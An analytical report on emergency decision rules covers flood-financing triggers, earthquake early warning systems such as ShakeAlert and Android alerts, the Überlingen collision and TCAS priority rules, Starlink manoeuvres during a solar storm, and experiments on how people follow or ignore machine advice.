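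In 2025, the UN and the Nigerian government agreed on a plan for floods along the Benue River in Adamawa State and set aside $7 million for it. The plan started in early September after a forecast by a computer model called GloFAS, which, according to the UN's food agency, WFP, predicted a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki within five days. Nigeria's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the flood forecasts before the money went out, according to Anticipation Hub (2025). So people still checked the model's forecast, but they did not have to find the money or decide what to spend it on.

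*From Pilot to Policy* (Katch, 2026) reports that the money reached 400,000 people, 140,000 of whom received cash. These figures don't measure the losses avoided. Katch, who writes for the UN office that coordinates these plans, quotes a Nigerian government adviser who saw families with their homes and seeds intact, but does not compare them with similar families who received nothing. In November 2025, officials and aid workers met in Adamawa for three days to review what had worked and what had failed, according to ReliefWeb's *Nigeria*.

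There is better evidence that these plans save time. When Cyclone Chido hit Mozambique in December 2024, CERF-funded work began within two weeks of landfall, compared with nearly two months under earlier grants. In the Philippines, CERF released money within two minutes of a plan's activation, three days before a super typhoon struck in November 2025. Local authorities there had long had good forecasts, but strict audit rules made it hard for them to spend disaster budgets before a storm, a problem that better forecasts could not have solved. A September 2025 law now allows such spending.

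A trigger can also come too late. In March 2025, Cyclone Jude crossed Mozambique's threshold only 36 hours before landfall, which left time to prepare evacuation centres and issue warnings but little else. The government's review recommended 96 hours instead. That would allow more kinds of help but would probably cause more false alarms, because forecasts four days ahead are less accurate.

Many places have no trigger. In Nigeria, WFP reported that the plan covered only four local government areas, while floods affected 112 across the region. Even a perfect trigger on the Benue could not have helped the areas outside the plan.

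Some plans now use AI forecasts. The Nigerian plan uses Google's Flood Hub as well as GloFAS, according to Anticipation Hub, although WFP's account of the September activation mentions only GloFAS. NetHope's *AI Supported Triggers for Cash Transfers, GiveDirectly* describes how the charity GiveDirectly uses Google's AI flood forecasts for cash payments in Nigeria and Bangladesh. The charity pays people once the forecast risk passes a set threshold, according to The Express Tribune's *Cash before the flood* (2025).

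A threshold of, say, 3,132 cubic metres per second is valid only for the model that planners used to choose it. If a new version predicts flows 10 percent higher on the same days, the old threshold will trigger payments too often. Developers update AI models frequently, so planners should recalculate the threshold for each new version before relying on that version.

### When the plan does not fit

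Planners tend to prepare for the last disaster, as Transpower did after 2001. Mozambique had long experience of cyclones, but Cyclone Idai in 2019 far exceeded what its systems could handle, according to the Climate Centre's *Future fit anticipatory action*. One remedy is to give each plan an expiry date, which forces a review. The aid group Welthungerhilfe's 2025 flood plan for communities in Adamawa was valid only until April 2026. Transpower's regional plan had no expiry date and was more than 15 years old when the national plan replaced it. Because a flood could arrive just after a plan lapses, an organisation can keep the old plan in force until it approves a new one, and hold a named person responsible for any delay.

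Some plans go out of date slowly. Mac Manus and colleagues found that the same New Zealand transformers received the largest currents in every simulated storm, whatever the direction of the storm's magnetic field. The same list of lines can therefore be used in very different storms, although it needs updating when the grid changes.

Planners cannot set a trigger for a disaster they did not foresee. Staff may also assume that nothing is wrong because no trigger has been met, and so fail to act (an omission error). A plan should therefore say that officials may act before a trigger is met, or without one. Transpower did so when it started switching in the South Island at G4, and CERF approved money for Cyclone Chido while Mozambique's plan was still a draft.

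The opposite danger is that staff follow the plan after the situation has changed. They need some freedom to depart from it, but with too much they treat the order as a guideline, as happened in Lee County. Transpower's staff could change which lines they disconnected without reconsidering whether a G5 storm called for action. In Cuba, national authorities must validate each activation after the UN tells them that a hurricane has crossed the threshold. Such a check works best if the plan lists the reasons for refusing, such as a faulty sensor or a blocked road. Without a list, officials may debate the whole decision again as the storm approaches.

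A second trigger can guard against a faulty forecast, but planners have to choose between acting only when both forecasts cross the threshold and acting when either one does. Suppose each forecast catches 80 percent of floods and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of seasons without a flood, and their errors are independent. The table shows the average results over 100 seasons, 20 of them with a flood, if each action costs 1 unit.

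| Act when | Floods caught | False alarms | Total cost if a missed flood costs 20 | Total cost if a missed flood costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen forecast crosses | 16 | 8 | 104 | 32 |
| Both forecasts cross | 13 | 1 | 158 | 28 |
| Either forecast crosses | 19 | 15 | 50 | 36 |

Requiring both forecasts to agree before acting leads to the greatest losses when a missed flood does great harm, even though the rule sounds cautious. It makes sense for costly actions that prevent only modest losses. If both forecasts rely on the same rainfall data, they will tend to be wrong together, so the choice of rule makes less difference.

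Plans also need a rule for when to end emergency actions. Transpower extended its emergency notices from midday to 8 pm on Sunday 12 May 2024, and the industry's review found that clearer criteria were needed for deciding when a storm has passed. Reconnecting the lines too soon exposes transformers to the next surge, but waiting too long leaves the grid short of spare lines. Transpower could, for example, require the storm current to stay below a set level for several hours before reconnecting them.

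Aid agencies cannot take back cash that families have spent, so they have to set any conditions for stopping a payment before they make it. Two days before Cyclone Chido's landfall, the UN's emergency relief coordinator approved funding on condition that wind speeds stayed high, and the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) released it only after receiving confirmation.

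## Emergencies that leave seconds or no time to consult

Transpower's staff had time to disconnect the lines themselves. An earthquake warning often arrives less than half a minute before the shaking, and two airliners can collide within a minute of the first alarm. With so little time, people can only let a machine act or immediately do what it recommends, so they have to decide beforehand when to do either.

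### Warnings that outrun the shaking

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground: P-waves, which travel at roughly 6 kilometres per second and do little damage, and S-waves, which travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second and cause most of the strong shaking. In *earthquake early warning*, sensors near the epicentre detect the P-waves, software estimates the earthquake's position, size and likely shaking, and an alert travels over networks far faster than either wave.

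If the alert reaches people *t* seconds after the earthquake starts, a town *d* kilometres from the epicentre gets about *d*/3.5 − *t* seconds of warning. If *t* is 15 seconds, a town 100 kilometres away gets about 14 seconds, but a town 50 kilometres away gets the alert just after the strong shaking begins. Rowan (2022), in *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role*, notes that no system can warn people very close to the epicentre in time.

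If a duty officer had to approve each earthquake alert and took ten seconds, the radius within which alerts come too late would grow from about 53 kilometres to 88, and the area would nearly triple. The people who lost their warning would be those facing the strongest shaking of anyone the system could have helped. The officer would have little besides the same sensor readings to check the alert against, so the review would probably catch few errors.

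A few seconds are enough to get under a table or step off a ladder. They are also enough for automatic equipment to slow or stop a train, one of the uses in USGS's *ShakeAlert®—Communication, Education, Outreach and Technical Engagement Strategic Vision*.

### ShakeAlert's errors

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, which began sending public alerts in California in 2019 and later in Oregon and Washington. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) checked the system's first four years. ShakeAlert reported 95 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, the threshold for public alerts, and 94 of them were real. However, it placed six of the real ones so far from their true location or time that they counted as false. It also missed four earthquakes entirely, all at the edge of its network.

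That record looks worse in the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System*, which lists 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes for the same period. Its count of misses is higher because it includes earthquakes that ShakeAlert detected but put in the wrong place or judged too weak. Alerts sent through the government's wireless system often arrived after the shaking had started, while those sent through phone apps generally took less than five seconds. Saunders and Wald (2025), in *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance*, also found many reports of late and missed alerts, which suggests that slow delivery can use up much of the time gained by fast detection.

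The magnitude of a large earthquake is the hardest to estimate, because the fault may still be breaking when the first estimate is due. In the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019, ShakeAlert's estimate was 0.8 units too low, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Performance during the 2019 Ridgecrest Earthquake Sequence* (2020). Each unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released about 16 times as much as the estimate implied. Los Angeles County should have received a public alert but didn't, because the predicted shaking there was too weak to trigger one.

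USGS set the threshold of 4.5 below the level at which damage is likely, to allow for such underestimates. This helped in December 2024, when a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino, California. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that ShakeAlert's first estimate, 15 seconds after the earthquake began, was only 5.6. A threshold of 6 would have delayed the alert until the estimate rose. Phones received about five million alerts, and places with potentially damaging shaking had at most 5 to 55 seconds of warning.

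A low threshold also lets more mistakes through. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area received the alert, according to a letter to USGS from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) and other members of Congress. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the alert to false readings from five stations. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres corrupted the data from three stations, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth picked up city noise.

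Requiring several stations to agree protects against errors only if the stations fail independently. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at a particular moment, the chance that five independent stations all do so is 1 in a thousand trillion. If one communications fault can corrupt three of them together, the five amount to only three separate sources, and a false alarm becomes a million times more likely. A phone owner had the same problem when alerts from the MyShake app and the government's wireless system looked like two confirmations but came from one error.

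By January 2026 USGS was changing how the software recognises false readings. USGS could also require agreement between stations on different communication lines, but where stations are sparse this would mean waiting for the waves to reach a more distant station.

### The warning that failed in Turkey

Many earthquake-prone countries have no dense network of seismometers, so Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses phones instead. An Android phone lying still can detect a P-wave with the sensor that rotates its screen, and a server combines reports from many phones, as Stogaitis (2025) explains in *Android Earthquake Alerts*. People likely to feel light shaking get a "Be Aware" notification. For stronger shaking, a "Take Action" alert fills the screen and sounds an alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb.

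At 4:17 am on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey. Google's system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Even at 4.9, an earthquake would have released less than one twenty-thousandth of the energy. The system sent only 469 Take Action alerts, and about half a million people got a quieter notification that would not have woken them. For a second large earthquake later that day, it sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and nearly four million notifications. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people.

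Google's researchers changed the detection algorithm and tested it on data from the first earthquake. In this simulation, it produced 10 million Take Action alerts, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and 67 million notifications. The result shows that the phones had collected enough data for a useful warning. It's weaker evidence that the system will do better in the next great earthquake, because the researchers already knew what the algorithm should have detected when they changed it.

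Later results are encouraging, though none involved such a large earthquake. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the typical error in the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. In a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Turkey in April 2025, the first alert went out after 8 seconds, and people who felt moderate to strong shaking had up to about 20 seconds of warning. Across all the system's earthquakes, however, only 36 percent of people who gave feedback said the alert had come before the shaking.

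Failing to warn people is worse here than warning them unnecessarily. In Google's survey, 79 percent of the people who received an alert but felt nothing still called it very helpful. People annoyed by an alert may have been less likely to answer, but even a much lower figure would suggest that Google can risk more unnecessary alerts to avoid another failure like the one in 2023.

### Two instructions above Lake Constance

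Everyone responds to an earthquake alert, even a false one, in the same way, by getting under a table. But two aircraft about to collide have to do different things, and each crew has to know that the other will do its part.

The *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (TCAS) aboard an aircraft tracks other aircraft nearby by their radio transponders, without help from the ground. It first plays a spoken alert, "traffic, traffic", to prepare the crew. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

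On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on crossing paths. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, gives the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
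| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain complies |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

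All 71 people died. A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight had pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. They had already begun a manoeuvre when the advisory came, and Klein's model of expert decisions suggests that new advice has little effect at that point.

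The controller was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and, without his knowledge, the visual warning of conflicts on his radar screen. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

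Even so, his plan might have worked. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The TCAS plan would have given them more room. The planes collided because the Tupolev crew descended under his plan while the Boeing crew descended under the TCAS plan.

Two crews are safer following the same source, which is a reason to defer to TCAS even if the controller is more accurate. If a controller picked a safe plan 99 times in 100 and TCAS did so 98 times, two crews that both obeyed TCAS would fail twice in 100 encounters. But if one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS, and the two sources disagreed half the time about which aircraft should climb, the crews would both climb or both descend in about half of all encounters.

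### One rule for both crews

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, had already circulated training objectives in 1997 telling pilots to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it. But BFU found the regulations incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, while the operator's rules also banned manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, described earlier incidents in which controllers had given instructions opposite to an advisory. EUROCONTROL staff were still preparing the bulletin when the collision happened.

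In October 2002 BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey the advisory whatever the controller said before, during or after it. The current British text, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ACAS is the regulators' general name for such systems. Once a pilot reports an advisory, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot returns to the previous clearance.

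There are few exceptions to following a collision-avoidance advisory, and most have their own alarm. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence, according to the controllers' guide *ACAS*. Seeing the other aircraft is a poor reason to disobey, because the crew may be looking at the wrong one, according to FlightGlobal's summary of advice to pilots. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the captain remains responsible for avoiding a collision, so a person stays in command even though the rule to follow the advisory removes a choice they have no time to make well.

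The rule works when both crews follow it. EUROCONTROL (2007) describes an encounter in which a controller's instructions again conflicted with TCAS. Both crews followed their TCAS advisories and passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. Learmount reported a near miss in which a controller told a Boeing 767 crew to "climb immediately" just before TCAS issued a descent advisory. The crew climbed and missed the other aircraft by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

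How often pilots comply is hard to say. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories from a year of European radar data. By the strict industry method, pilots were following 38 percent of them correctly after eight seconds and 55 percent after twelve. Based on an early version of the study, IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, warned in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that 34 percent of the aircraft had manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

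That last figure is probably too high. Pilots have five seconds to react, and the standard manoeuvre then changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. An aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS calls for a climb will be climbing at only about 450 after eight seconds, even if the pilot responds correctly. Under the strict method, the pilot is marked down for climbing at less than 1,200. Michalski and Drozdowski's second method allows for this, and by that measure 55 percent of responses were correct after eight seconds and another 31 percent were in the right direction but too weak. For "climb" and "descend" advisories, opposite responses fell to around 5 percent, but correct compliance never exceeded 33 percent by either method.

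Most pilots appear to accept the rule, but many carry it out poorly, and the study did not investigate why. One remedy is to automate the manoeuvre, and Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director to help crews fly advisories correctly. Another is to measure compliance and tell pilots how they did. IATA, the airlines' association, planned to give participating airlines such figures from 2025, using the second method.

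### What TCAS can teach about AI

TCAS does not use machine learning. Engineers wrote its rules and can test them in simulated encounters. The two aircraft at Überlingen carried the same version. TCAS advice covers only vertical movement for well under a minute, and everyone involved wants the same outcome.

An organisation that uses AI can still settle such conflicts the way aviation did. If an AI system and a human adviser may give opposite instructions in the last seconds, the organisation has to decide beforehand which one prevails and write down the exceptions. Everyone who might give instructions also has to know when to stop. The order of priority has to be the same for everyone whose actions must fit together, because one person following the procedures correctly may not be enough, as happened to the Boeing's captain at Überlingen, who could not save his aircraft.

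The trust that TCAS has earned does not carry over to learned models. A learned model may fail on an input unlike anything in its training data, and an update can change its behaviour in cases that nobody retested. Two AI systems from different companies may also have no way of coordinating. If one advises a grid operator to send power east across a border and the other advises the neighbouring operator to send it west, both operators can follow the advice exactly and cause a blackout. A rule that people must follow AI advice then needs a second rule requiring the systems to coordinate.

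### When thousands of satellites move together

Low Earth orbit had no such rule in May 2024. The solar storm that led Transpower to disconnect its lines also increased the drag on satellites. One satellite lost 180 metres of altitude a day, up from 38 before the storm (Parker and Linares, 2024, *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*). SpaceX's Starlink satellites maintain their orbits automatically, so they fired their thrusters to regain the altitude they had lost.

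On an ordinary day, about 300 satellites raised their orbits. Parker said in a talk reported by SpaceNews that nearly 5,000 did so on one day after the storm, almost all of them Starlink satellites. This was about half of all active satellites. In the comparable storm of 2003, the daily number rose from about 10 to 20 or 30.

To forecast collisions, trackers usually project every object's path seven days ahead and look for close approaches, using whatever plans operators have shared. In May 2024, official forecasts badly underestimated the storm even a day ahead, and SpaceX found errors of 20 kilometres in its one-day predictions of satellite positions. Satellites then moved on plans made at most a few hours earlier, so the trackers had to start again from the new positions. Parker said that for days it was impossible to predict collisions, and that many operators kept making avoidance manoeuvres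 that were pointless because the forecasts were wrong.

Each operator had good reason to raise its satellites, because a sinking satellite drifts out of its place in the constellation and may endanger others lower down. But a forecast for any two satellites holds only if neither makes an unplanned move. When 3 percent of satellites move on a given day, the forecasts for about 94 percent of pairs still hold, since 0.97 × 0.97 is 0.94. When half of them move, the forecasts for only 25 percent of pairs hold. The true loss was smaller, because an operator can recalculate forecasts for pairs within its own fleet, but it cannot do this for pairs that include a competitor's satellite without knowing the competitor's plans.

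The satellites moved together because they followed similar rules in the same storm. Testing one satellite's software would not have revealed the problem, since one satellite climbing back to its orbit does almost no harm. To find it, designers would have had to simulate the whole fleet, and other companies' fleets, in bad conditions.

No one had reported a collision from the storm by July 2024, so the evidence is about lost forecasts. In *Thousands of satellites had to suddenly manoeuvre during May's solar storm* (Bowler, 2024), Brett Carter, a space physicist not involved in the research, said SpaceX was right to look after its satellites. But he objected that nobody had coordinated the movements or communicated them openly. He also wanted more detail on the researchers' method, which inferred manoeuvres from public tracking data.

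Coordination has advanced slowly. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department began offering collision warnings to a first group of operators through its civilian Traffic Coordination System for Space. A storm in October still broke the May record, partly because SpaceX had launched hundreds more satellites. Better warnings do not stop satellites from moving at the same time. Linares and Parker's *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm* recommends better storm forecasts, collision checks that still work during storms, and more communication between operators.

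Operators could also take turns. If 5,000 of 10,000 satellites climbed over four days instead of one, only an eighth of all the satellites would move each day, and about 77 percent of the forecasts for pairs would stay valid until the next day's update. The last group would wait three extra days and sink roughly half a kilometre farther if it kept losing 180 metres a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is flying below, so the companies would have to agree on the order before the storm and allow exceptions for satellites in immediate danger.

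### What is left for a commander to decide

*An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) cites a 2023 report that Starlink satellites made 25,000 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in six months, or nearly 140 a day. Nobody can approve these manoeuvres one by one, so people stay in command by deciding when the machine may act, what it may do and what makes it stop, and then checking how it performed.

Suppose stopping a railway's trains costs 50,000 dollars and prevents an average loss of 5 million dollars when strong shaking comes. By the cost-loss rule, a railway that receives ShakeAlert messages should stop its trains when the chance of strong shaking reaches 1 percent. A hospital deciding whether to interrupt surgery would need a much higher threshold. ShakeAlert's scientists have not settled which unwanted alerts matter most, and *Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities* (2025)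 says the answer varies widely with how people receive the alerts. The railway's managers therefore have to set their own threshold.

They also have to limit the automatic action. A train can slow down with little harm if the alert is false, but stopping in a tunnel during a real emergency might strand passengers. A low threshold for acting automatically would be reckless in military air defence, where a wrong action can kill.

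Stop conditions have to cover errors in the information the machine uses as well as faults in the machine itself. Parker said that during the May 2024 storm, operators had been confident in position estimates that were wrong. A satellite operator could suspend avoidance manoeuvres, and tell other operators, when its recent predictions have missed by more than a set distance. After a false alarm, the railway might similarly ignore further alerts from the group of stations involved until an engineer has cleared them, provided that other stations still cover the line.

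Reviews depend on someone releasing the figures. USGS published a preliminary explanation of its false alert within six weeks. Google told the BBC in 2023 that its system had "performed well" in the Turkish earthquakes, and its researchers took more than two years to publish the details of the failure. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that civil protection authorities do not decide whether Google's system warns the population. Google describes its alerts as a supplement to national systems, but Harold Tobin, who directs the seismic network in the Pacific Northwest, worries that some governments may decide they no longer need their own. A government that relies on the alerts cannot change Google's threshold, but it can survey residents after each earthquake to find out who got which alert, and when.

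## What experiments show about people advised by machines

Rules require pilots to follow TCAS. Most people advised by a machine have no such rule and must decide each time whether to follow the advice. Researchers have studied these decisions since the 1990s. In some experiments people followed a machine's advice despite plain evidence against it, and in others they ignored correct advice.

### The simulated cockpit

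The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias and measured it in flight simulators. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six. The table gives the average number of correct responses. Skitka did not report how students without the aid did at the six events where the aid gave wrong instructions, but that figure can be calculated from the other totals.

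| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions (commission errors), even though the gauges and map were on the same screen. Yet they did better overall, because the aid was usually right. At these error rates, the aid would have stopped being useful if it had failed at more than about 20 percent of events. It would also have done more harm than good if mistakes at the 12 events where it failed had been more than 1.8 times as harmful as mistakes at the other events.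 This is quite possible in an emergency, since a machine may fail in the unusual situations that are most dangerous.

Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

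To find out why people do this, Skitka gave other students written scenarios that set out the computer's advice, the gauge readings and how reliable each was. These students showed no overall preference for the computer. She concluded that people in the simulator had not looked at the gauges, rather than that they had looked and trusted the computer more. If so, a commander who sees the contrary evidence next to the recommendation is much less likely to make a commission error.

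The scenarios also revealed a bias toward action. When 61 students had to decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor, they tended to follow whichever source recommended a shutdown, especially if a leak could harm the public. Lee County's officials showed no such bias before Hurricane Ian, perhaps because evacuating a real coast is much harder than choosing an option on a form.

Omission errors are still a problem with newer systems. Designers can make an AI withhold its advice when its prediction is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, in a study of clinicians, this reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased the number of cases they missed.

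### The robot in the smoke

In 2016 the engineer Paul Robinette and his colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building during a simulated fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how 42 volunteers, most of them college students, each followed a robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot". On the way, it took some volunteers into the wrong room and drove in circles. Once each volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

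*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. In other trials, people followed a robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Some followed one towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable. Smoke filled the corridor the volunteers had come through, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting may still lead people correctly to a fire exit. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because people could see that the robot's advice was bad. But Georgia Tech says only that some people followed that advice, and that others questioned the robot once it made obvious errors during the emergency.

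The same researchers had found the opposite in virtual environments, where people did not follow a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in real danger may make people trust a machine more. The physical test also put a solid robot in front of people who were alone in a smoky corridor and had little time to look around. Being alone may have mattered, because in a simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most participants followed groups of people running towards a different exit instead of following the robot.

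### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Dispatchers in Copenhagen made the opposite error in real emergencies. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description before telling the caller to start chest compressions. Dispatchers fail to recognise up to 25 percent of cardiac arrests during the call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. Copenhagen's ambulance service used a machine learning model that analysed each call live and updated every second its estimate of the chance that the call involved a cardiac arrest.

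*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the model that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Each time the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, it randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or only recorded it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. After excluding false alerts and other ineligible calls, the researchers compared 654 real cardiac arrests.

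| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet across all the calls the model processed, it identified 85.0 percent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers identified 77.5 percent.

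The trial does not rule out a benefit from the alerts. A rough calculation from its figures puts their effect on recognition between a loss of 2 percentage points and a gain of 7. Blomberg and colleagues chose the number of calls to detect a gain of 10 points, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5 percent of these arrests without an alert, so a gain that large was impossible. The trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, and these were evidently easier than average for dispatchers to recognise too. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better when the alerts were hidden.

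Still, if the dispatchers had accepted every alert, they would have recognised all 22 of the arrests they missed in the group with alerts, and recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner on average. There are several possible reasons why they didn't accept them all.

The alert came on average 83 seconds into the call, when the dispatcher had probably already begun to form a view. Dispatchers who saw it recognised the cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert, compared with 22 seconds when it was hidden. They seem to have carried on with their own questions and reached their conclusion at almost the same time as they would have without help. This fits Klein's model of expert decisions, in which late advice is hard to act on.

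Dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts, because 82 percent were false. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with simulated drones, notes that in earlier research false alarms and misses affected people's use of a machine differently. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how people will respond. But the false alerts in Copenhagen may have damaged trust less than the 82 percent figure suggests. In nearly two-thirds of them, the patient got the full cardiac arrest response anyway, presumably because the dispatcher could tell that the patient was gravely ill, so the alert would not have looked like a bad mistake.

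Training and procedure may also have played a part. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have given dispatchers more education about the model. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the model gave no reasons for its alerts, so a dispatcher who disagreed with one had nothing to check. The trial did not vary the training, the explanations or the instructions, so it cannot separate their effects. Timing is the explanation with the most direct support, since the researchers measured the dispatchers' pace and found almost no change.

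Under a stricter procedure of accepting every alert, including those that were hidden, dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests and given 1,519 more calls the full emergency response. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, and a 2.7 percent increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the 54 patients would have survived because of it and on who would have waited longer for an ambulance. The service's managers can judge that better than a dispatcher with a caller on the line. If they decided it was worthwhile, they could have issued a standing order to accept every alert.

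Faster recognition alone would not have been enough either. Even in the group with alerts, dispatchers recognised 296 arrests but started CPR instructions in only 206 calls. Some callers could not reach the patient, so dispatchers could not have helped in every case.

### Instructions and descriptions

The wording of advice can change how much influence it has. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were supposed to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary called him white or African-American,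 and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group had no AI advice. The others saw the output of a language model, which the researchers had either trained to favour calling the police for African-American and Muslim men or left without that bias. Some of these participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a message that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence, which described the situation without telling them what to do.

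Without AI advice, participants showed no significant racial or religious bias. When the biased model gave instructions, the odds that clinicians would call the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. The results for non-experts were similar. When the model gave descriptions instead, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant difference.

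The researchers also measured how strongly people followed the model, regardless of the patient. The table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the model's output favoured it.

| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Instruction, biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Description, unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Description, biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

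For someone who would otherwise call the police half the time, a ratio of 2.74 raises the chance to 73 percent, and a ratio of 1.57 raises it to 61 percent. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and the last two ratios for non-experts and the last one for clinicians are statistically indistinguishable from 1.

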